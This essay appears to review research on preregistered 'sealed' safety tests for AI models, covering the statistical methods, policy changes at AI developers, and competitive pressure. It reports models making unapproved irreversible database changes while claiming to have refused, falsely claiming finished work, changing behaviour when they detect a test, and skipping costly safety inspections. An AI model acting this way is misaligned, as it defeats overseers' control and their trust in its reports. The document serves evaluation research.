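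The drop under map-reduce may not mean that the models behaved less safely. When the scaffold split up a multiple-choice question, it usually left out the answer options. Gringras ran a follow-up on 220 items in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. On the sycophancy items, the models gave safe answers 33.7% of the time with options and 53.3% without. The two formats also used different scoring methods, so the gap reflects the whole measurement procedure. Gringras settled the design of the follow-up before collecting its data but labels it exploratory because the main results had suggested it.

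The study departed from its plan in several ways:

- Gringras replaced the registered statistical model with a simpler one.
- A sixth model joined the five registered ones before the scores were unblinded.
- A configuration error halved the maximum length of answers in the scaffolds.
- The planned check of 1,000 to 2,000 alternative analyses shrank to 18 main ones and 384 exploratory ones.
- The main analysis used only the short versions of the prompts.

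The most serious problem was with the sycophancy test. The registered items were factual questions about AI systems, such as whether the model uses a certain mechanism, and had nothing to do with pleasing users. Gringras registered a replacement in an addendum and kept the 12,000 responses to the original items as a control. Readers can see this because they can compare the paper with a public plan. The benchmarks were also public, so this was not a sealed test, and the models may have seen the questions in training.

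Claude Opus 4.6 was one of the models tested and also helped build the testing software. Without its results, the drop under map-reduce was 5.6 points instead of 7.3, so the main finding doesn't depend on them.

### An audit with models held back for confirmation

In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) studied agents that can change a company's database, and held back models instead of test items. In one task, the agent had to stop and wait for approval before making an irreversible change. After each run, a program compared the database with its original state, so the agent's own account didn't affect the score.

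Khurdi developed the 20 tasks and the hypotheses on four models, then registered what would confirm or overturn each claim. Khurdi then tested the claims on three other models that had never run the tasks. Khurdi also tested two frontier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, but labeled those results exploratory in the plan, so they did not count toward any confirmed claim. The nine models completed 2,128 runs in total.

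The confirmatory test overturned the finding that Khurdi had most wanted to report. During development, Llama 3.3 70B had made the unapproved change in 12 of 16 runs while saying it had refused, and Khurdi suspected that agents generally disguise damage this way. But one of the new models did the damage openly in all 12 of its damaging runs, and another disguised it in only one of four. The Llama runs still prove that this failure can happen, and the test refuted only the generalization, which depended on the models Khurdi had happened to try first.

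The claim that held up was that damage is unpredictable. On the new models, five combinations of model and task caused damage, 42 times in all, but none caused it on every run. A single clean run is therefore weak evidence of safety. Claude Opus 4.6 made the unapproved change in 5 of 32 runs, so an auditor who ran the task once would miss the problem 84% of the time. The auditor would need about 18 runs to reduce that chance below 5%.

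Khurdi was less successful at confirming how often a single run misses a problem. For the development models, the average miss rate was 80% across 13 damaging combinations. For the new models it was 57.5%, but across only five damaging combinations, and the plan required at least eight. Khurdi could have reached eight by adding weaker models, but instead reported the result as underpowered. The plan was also ambiguous about how to average. Giving more weight to combinations with more damage lowers the 57.5% to 49.4%, just below the 50% needed for success.

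Five combinations are also too few to show that tasks which always cause damage are rare. None of the five caused damage every time, but up to 45% of damaging combinations still could. Khurdi had designed the tasks to cause damage some of the time and used the same 20 for development and confirmation, so the results carry over to new models better than to new tasks. The August alignment study by Chen and colleagues instead kept a different test for the end.

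### Controlling false discoveries while searching for failures

A search for failures has to be adaptive, since each answer helps determine where to look next. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind developed a method that keeps much of this flexibility. It looks for patterns of behavior, such as a model writing longer recipes for a certain dish in French than in English, rather than single examples, such as one long recipe.

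Language models are bad at telling real patterns from spurious ones. When Madras and colleagues let them search for patterns and judge the evidence themselves, the false discovery rate ranged from about 40% to nearly 100%, depending on the search method. The researchers estimated the rate by trying to replicate each discovery with 100 new queries.

One remedy is to use half the queries for the search and the other half to test what it finds. This brought the false discovery rate close to the 10% target but found 36% fewer true patterns with the same total number of queries. The new method, DISCO, combines searching and testing:

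1. An agent proposes a hypothesis or returns to an earlier one.
2. The target model answers a fresh batch of queries, and a program calculates a p-value.
3. The program converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it by the hypothesis's earlier e-values.
4. It freezes the hypothesis when the product reaches a ceiling, 50 in the main experiments, or after three batches.
5. When the queries run out, the program decides which hypotheses to accept.

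The conversion is $E = \kappa p^{\kappa - 1}$, with $\kappa$ fixed in advance between 0 and 1. If $\kappa$ is 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of 5, and three such batches give 125. The final step accepts the $k$ hypotheses with the most evidence, for the largest $k$ at which the weakest of them has an e-value of at least

$$\frac{K}{\alpha k},$$

where $K$ is the number of hypotheses tested and $\alpha$ is the target false discovery rate. If the agent tested 20 hypotheses with a 10% target, it could accept four if each had an e-value of at least 50.

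Earlier methods required researchers to fix $K$, the number of hypotheses, before starting. If they had allowed for 100 hypotheses and the agent tested only 20, the threshold for accepting four would be 250 instead of 50. DISCO uses the number actually tested. Normally this would be invalid, because the results influence how many hypotheses the agent tries. DISCO weakens that influence by showing the agent only the earlier hypotheses, the number of batches each has had and a rough category for its evidence. The agent can pursue promising ideas and drop poor ones, but it never sees the target model's answers. This restriction resembles the one-bit feedback that Bertran and colleagues used, but DISCO applies it to a search for behaviors.

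The guarantee includes a small allowance for false hypotheses that reach the ceiling by luck. This allowance averaged about 3% in these experiments. DISCO kept the false discovery rate within the 10% target and found more true patterns than the other methods with the same guarantee. Some of these results come from a variant that shows the agent more detail but has a weaker guarantee.

The five tasks, which concerned recipe lengths, cautious wording, the colors of cats, left- and right-handed people, and mirror images, were all harmless, so DISCO's performance on dangerous behavior is unknown. Its guarantee also covers only the kind of prompts it used, and Madras and colleagues leave open whether the patterns would appear with other kinds. Within those limits, DISCO could replace a separate test for many claims about how a model tends to behave. Developers deciding whether to release a model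 would still need to check its final version on prompts that resemble real use.

### When the test measures the wrong thing

If Gringras had sealed the original sycophancy items without examining them closely, the study would have produced a precise, preregistered answer to the wrong question. Scoring can go wrong in the same way. Khurdi's tasks came with a program that checked only the parts of the database that the task mentioned. On the approval task, the new models did damage in 20 runs, and the program counted 18 of them as successes, so a sealed test that used this program would have certified the agents.

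The plan should name the scoring method, but naming a method doesn't make it accurate, so someone should try it on other data before the test is sealed, by reading some of the answers and checking the scores against them. Gringras found that replacing the language-model judge with a simple keyword search for refusals would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

The prompts may also differ from those the model will receive in use. Kaur points out that a model with no failures on one set of prompts could still fail at any rate on another, unless there is reason to think the two sets are alike. AdvBench and a similar benchmark differed measurably from 9,089 real user queries. The benchmarks could still resemble real attacks, because ordinary users rarely attempt any, but there is no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

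Sealing keeps the questions from the people and agents who develop a model, but the model still receives them during the test and may recognize that it is being tested. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which concludes that models now distinguish tests from real use and change their behavior accordingly. Running more trials doesn't solve this. If a model behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test, 3,000 clean answers mostly share one cause, and the calculation for independent trials no longer applies. Checking the procedure on a model known to be dangerous may not help either, because that model might show its abilities while the model under test hides its own.

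### Warnings that should not wait

The argument for sealed tests is strongest for claims that a model is safe, because a false assurance can lead to the release of a dangerous model, while a false warning usually causes a delay. Under Kaur's decision rule, if a developer considers a model equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable, and an unsafe release would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the test must shift the odds toward safety by a factor of 100. If an unsafe model fails in 0.1% of trials and an acceptable one in 0.05%, that shift requires about 9,200 trials without a failure.

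The same reasoning supports publishing a warning on much less evidence. If an agent has twice made an irreversible change without approval, the company using it can respond that day by requiring a person to confirm such changes. A sealed test could later show how common the problem is and whether the restriction should stay. The warning should give the number of attempts and describe what the agent did, but not estimate how often the failure will happen in ordinary use. Khurdi could have warned users of the Llama model immediately, but a warning that most agents disguise their damage would have been wrong.

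Warnings can also do harm, for instance by leading people to abandon a useful safeguard. A claim that a safeguard makes a model more dangerous on average is a comparison, so it should get the same test as a claim that the safeguard makes the model safer. If delay could cause harm, the company can limit the model's permissions while the test runs.

### Errors shared by many studies

A decision to release a model usually rests on many studies, and the overall conclusion can be wrong even if each study passes a sealed test. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute make this argument about plans to have AI agents do alignment research. They assume that the agents aren't deliberately sabotaging the work.

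Much of this research requires judgments that are hard to check. Researchers can't safely test whether a powerful model would cause a catastrophe by giving it the chance, so they study substitutes such as honesty tests or smaller models. They then have to judge how much the results reveal about the powerful model. Bowkis and colleagues call such tasks "hard-to-supervise" because human judgment about them is systematically flawed. Agents trained to satisfy human reviewers will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers don't notice.

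Errors can also enter when researchers combine the evidence. Suppose a model is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues its own goal, and each of ten studies has a 30% chance of missing this. If their errors were independent, all ten would miss it about six times in a million ($0.3^{10}$). But suppose all ten rely on the same assumption about how models behave, which has a 10% chance of being false, and all ten miss the scheming if it is. The chance that they all miss it is then at least 10%. Bowkis and colleagues expect more overlap of this kind among AI agents than among human researchers, because agents often share the same weights and training data. Agents can also produce so many studies that a reviewer may not notice what they have in common.

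Scientists usually correct such mistakes when later work contradicts them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't depend on this, because the contradicting evidence might come from a dangerous model already in use. The same risk is the main objection to relying on replication alone. Replicating agents may also repeat the mistake if they are copies of the original ones.

The argument is mostly theoretical. Bowkis and colleagues cite evidence that current models misreport their work, including a test in which GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible coding task in 29% of samples. But they concede that many such errors are still easy to catch. Nobody has measured how strongly the errors in agents' safety research are correlated. Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying the problem with completed research projects too recent to be in a model's training data. Researchers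 already know how those projects turned out, so they could see which mistakes agents make and whether human reviewers notice them.

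## Do sealed tests put a developer at a competitive disadvantage?

A developer that waits for a sealed test before releasing a model may lose customers to a rival that doesn't wait. But the test may also save the developer from costly mistakes or make its claims more credible. No published study appears to have measured the net effect, so both sides rely on reasoning and on evidence from related areas, such as pauses in AI development and the registration of drug trials.

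### The case that they do

The developer that runs the test bears the whole delay, but others share the benefit. If the test shows that a safeguard works, rivals can copy it. If the test prevents an accident, the whole industry avoids a loss of public trust. A rival that skips the test gets these benefits and also releases sooner.

Suppose six developers compete, and each test that one of them runs is worth 0.5 units to each developer. A test costs the developer running it 1 unit in staff and computing time, plus 2 units in sales lost to rivals if nobody else tests. A developer that tests alone gains 0.5 units and loses 3, so it is 2.5 units worse off. If all six test, none loses sales to the others, so each gains 3 units, spends 1, and is 2 units better off. These numbers are invented, but they show how all six could be better off testing even though none wants to be the only one.

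This is a collective action problem, a term that Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses to explain why the company no longer promises to pause by itself. If one developer paused while others went ahead, Anthropic argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". That argument is about pauses in development, which could last for months or years. It applies less strongly to a sealed test that takes a few days, because the developer would lose much less time.

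### Replies to the argument

Agents can keep searching during a test, so confirming an intermediate finding may delay the project very little. But a release that depends on the result has to wait until the test ends. By then the frozen model may be out of date, and a result for that model doesn't automatically apply to its successor.

A developer can shorten the wait by preparing the test while the model is still in training. The plan, fresh prompts and scoring rules don't require the finished model, so only running the test and reviewing the results have to come afterwards.

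Skipping confirmation can also slow a developer down, because false leads waste computing time. The statistical gate that Gao and colleagues tested sharply reduced the share of accepted changes that did harm, but it reused its validation data, so the result supports careful checking more than it supports sealed tests. The developer's benefit from confirmation is also less certain for safety claims. A developer soon notices if a training method doesn't work, but a false claim that a model is safe may harm other people without harming the developer.

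Credible claims might win over customers and regulators. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argue that giving outside evaluators more access can increase trust among governments, regulators and customers. They note that companies often arrange outside assessments that no law requires, which suggests that the companies see some value in them. This doesn't show that the value would justify a longer or stricter test. Customers would also have to understand how a sealed test differs from an ordinary benchmark score.

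### How much time testing gets

Outside evaluators often have little time to test a model before its release. Charnock and colleagues found that they had anywhere from no time to more than 20 business days. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. More time would let evaluators design new tests, fix mistakes and repeat runs, but it would occupy the developer's staff and could disrupt the release schedule. An evaluator with five days could run a sealed test prepared in advance, but would struggle to design a good one in that time.

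Deadlines can lower the quality of a developer's own tests too. Anthropic's first policy required a full round of evaluations every three months. The company finished one round three days late and reported that the extra time had produced better evaluations. In October 2024, it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

In the same revision, Anthropic stopped using evaluations specified in advance to decide whether a model was approaching a dangerous level of capability. It said these tests could miss new risks or set off false alarms, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. This is a good reason not to write particular tests into a long-lived policy. A sealed test is more flexible because the developer can write a new plan for each model, as long as it fixes the plan before opening the data.

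Some tests take too long to finish before a release. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out whether its models increase the risk of biological weapons. In announcing its new policy, Anthropic (2026) said that more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. In May 2025, when it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low, it turned on stronger safeguards and continued releasing models without waiting for an answer.

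A developer could handle a slow sealed test in the same way, by releasing the model with precautions and relaxing them only if the test succeeds. This avoids most of the delay, but precautions such as filters for dangerous requests also block some harmless ones. The approach also works only if the precautions are reliable enough.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Several developers' safety policies account for competition. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened, announce the change publicly and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

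Anthropic's policy changed more fundamentally. As late as May 2025, Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The policy had an exception, which Williams and Freund trace in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* from an "extreme emergency" clause in 2023 to a broader one in 2024. The later clause allowed Anthropic to relax its requirements if a rival was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections.

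In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The version of its policy in force since July 2026 contains three promises that depend on what competitors do. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which could automate or dramatically speed up AI research.

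| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall risk reduction, delaying if necessary |
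| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

As Williams and Freund point out, the old policy started with strict requirements that Anthropic could relax if its rivals were careless. The new one starts with weaker requirements and becomes stricter if rivals are careful or far behind. Anthropic can also still pause in other circumstances.

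None of these promises requires a test specified in advance. But the second applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence about its competitors' safety, and sealed tests run by outsiders could supply some of that evidence. A careful competitor's test results could therefore help trigger Anthropic's promise to wait. The promise depends on all of Anthropic's competitors, however, so a single one that published no convincing evidence would keep it from applying.

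Anthropic gave other reasons for the change besides competition. Its tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the planned security measures might be impossible for one company to achieve. Under the old policy, deciding that a model had crossed certain thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop or slow development. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) that he felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities, although he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions.

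A sealed test would reduce this pressure when someone interprets the result, because the rule for doing so would already exist. The developer might instead face the pressure when choosing the rule, so an outsider should approve that too. No rule can make a test useful if it doesn't distinguish dangerous models from safe ones, which was part of Anthropic's problem.

Critics argue that the change damaged trust. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression of a binding promise.

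Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks and that other companies will weaken their own policies. But they came to view the policy change more favorably, because they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they preferred an honest policy to one it wouldn't follow. They also welcomed its new public risk reports, but noted that Anthropic still largely assesses itself.

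The same problem would affect a promise to run sealed tests. A developer could revise the promise if waiting became expensive, and customers who knew this would trust the promise less from the start. A modest promise that the developer can keep, such as a short sealed test of its main safeguard, might therefore earn more trust than an ambitious one.

### How medicine bound every sponsor at once

Clinical trial registration shows how a common rule can reduce this kind of disadvantage. A company that registers a drug trial tells its rivals what it is testing and when, so it has a reason not to register if they don't. In 2004, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which included the editors of *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, announced a rule for all sponsors. For trials that began enrolling patients after July 1, 2005, the member journals would consider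 publishing the results only if the sponsor had registered the trial before the first patient enrolled.

The rule applied equally to companies, universities and governments, so none of them could gain an advantage by leaving trials unregistered unless it gave up publishing them in these journals. Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, found that the number of registered trials rose 73% in those months, from 13,153 to 22,714.

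Reported results also changed after registration became available. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of heart disease treatments, all funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, all registered, only two (8%) did. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome, so researchers could have reported many more successes if they had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards.

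This is suggestive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of registration. Standard treatment may have improved over the same period, leaving less room for new drugs to show a benefit. The study also compares trials from before and after 2000, when ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so it doesn't test the 2005 rule.

The rule did not ensure compliance either. Mathieu and colleagues (2009), in *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials*, checked 323 published trials. Fewer than half had been adequately registered, and in 31% of the adequately registered trials, the main outcome in the paper differed from the registered one.

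The comparison between drug trials and sealed AI tests fails in several ways. Drug companies already had to run trials for approval, so registration added only a form to a project that took years. A sealed test may add a whole experiment to a release schedule measured in weeks. Patents protect a drug while the company runs its trials, whereas an AI developer's lead may disappear in months. A drug also stays the same during a trial, but AI developers keep changing their models.

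The journal editors had power over sponsors because they controlled publication, which sponsors wanted. An AI company can release a model and publish its safety claims on its own website without a journal's approval. A rule from a conference such as NeurIPS would affect researchers who want to publish there but wouldn't delay a company's product. Governments, large customers or insurers would have more influence over releases if they required the same evidence from every developer.

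### The White House deadlines

The United States has the beginnings of a common rule. In September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that covered internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. In December, they agreed on dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

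- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
- By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

Neither the auditor commitment nor the internal-standards commitment requires companies to specify tests in advance. A company could meet both deadlines and still choose its measures and thresholds after seeing the results. The companies also set no date for the auditors to finish, so a model could be on sale long before its audit ends.

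The commitments could still become the basis for a shared rule. The internal standards could require each company to freeze a model and a test plan before measuring a safeguard, and the auditor could hold the test data. If all six adopted the same requirement, none would lose sales to the others by following it. They would still pay for the tests and could lose customers to developers outside the accord, including those in China.

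The dates alone can't guarantee that. The semi-official calendar is part of an accord that a Semafor report, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls "nonbinding." Each company will also write its own standards, so one could promise much less than another. An industry body might instead set a shared standard. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the head of the government's AI task force may let companies set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security.

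Another government measure, an executive order of June 2026, could reduce the delay. It created a voluntary 30-day window in which security agencies can examine a model before its release, though Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the order gave them no power to block the release. A developer that already plans to wait for this review could run a sealed test at the same time, with little or no further delay.

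A common rule would also need to allow for differences between companies, since a fixed cost is a heavier burden for a small developer than for Google. Anthropic's recommendations for regulation include sparing smaller developers unnecessary work. The rule could apply only to claims used to decide whether to release a model or use a safeguard, which is the narrower standard discussed earlier.

### Do models skip safety checks that cost something?

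Competitive pressure could also affect research agents. If a developer tells an agent to save time or computing power, the agent may decide not to look for evidence that could delay a release. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) tested this kind of choice with a benchmark called SAFE.

In each scenario, a model had to decide whether to deploy a system in a field such as healthcare or cybersecurity. It could inspect safety evidence first or deploy immediately. A successful deployment earned 100 points, a failed one lost 150, and halting earned nothing. Tafveez varied the chance that an inspection would reveal a problem, the severity of the problem and the penalty for inspecting.

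When the evidence was available in a named report, Claude Opus 4.8 inspected it in 96% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 72%, GPT-5.5 in 68% and o3 in 48%. All four inspected more often when the possible harm was severe. A separate experiment on 50 scenarios isolated the effect of cost.

| Model | Inspected when free | Inspected at a cost of 60 points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 72% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 33% |
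| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 32% |
| o3 | 100% | 18% |

Tafveez chose some of these scenarios because models had often skipped the inspection in them, so the percentages don't estimate how often models skip checks in general. The large drop within the same scenarios is more informative.

Skipping an expensive check can be the best way to score points. Let $p$ be the chance of a problem and $c$ the cost of inspecting. Suppose that every problem would cause a failure, and that an inspection would always find it and lead the model to halt. The expected scores are then

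$$\text{skip: } 100(1-p) - 150p, \qquad \text{inspect: } 100(1-p) - c.$$

Inspecting is better when $150p > c$, where $p$ is the chance of a problem and $c$ is the number of points deducted for inspecting. At a 10% chance of a problem, an inspection is worth at most 15 points, so a model that refuses to lose 60 points for one is maximizing its score. The score leaves out any harm to patients or customers, much as a developer's profits may leave out harm to the public.

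The models didn't simply follow this calculation, though. Raising the chance of a problem from 10% to 70% increases the maximum value of an inspection from 15 points to 105, but the inspection rate rose by at most 21 percentage points. Their explanations still relied overwhelmingly on expected value, so a supervisor who read only the explanations could misjudge what drove the decisions.

Tafveez found little sign that the models avoided evidence because they would then have to fix a problem. When inspection was free, a duty to fix problems had little effect unless the prompt also mentioned possible delay or cancellation, which lowered o3's inspection rate to 40%. When inspection was expensive, the same language about duties raised GPT-5.5's rate from 33% to 55% and Claude Opus 4.8's from 72% to 96%. Tafveez suggests that this language may have made inspection look like a required procedure.

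These were written scenarios with points at stake, not real releases, and newer models may behave differently. But an agent that must decide whether to run a sealed test would face a similar choice, especially if its instructions reward speed. A developer can remove that choice by having the release software reject any model that lacks a required test result.
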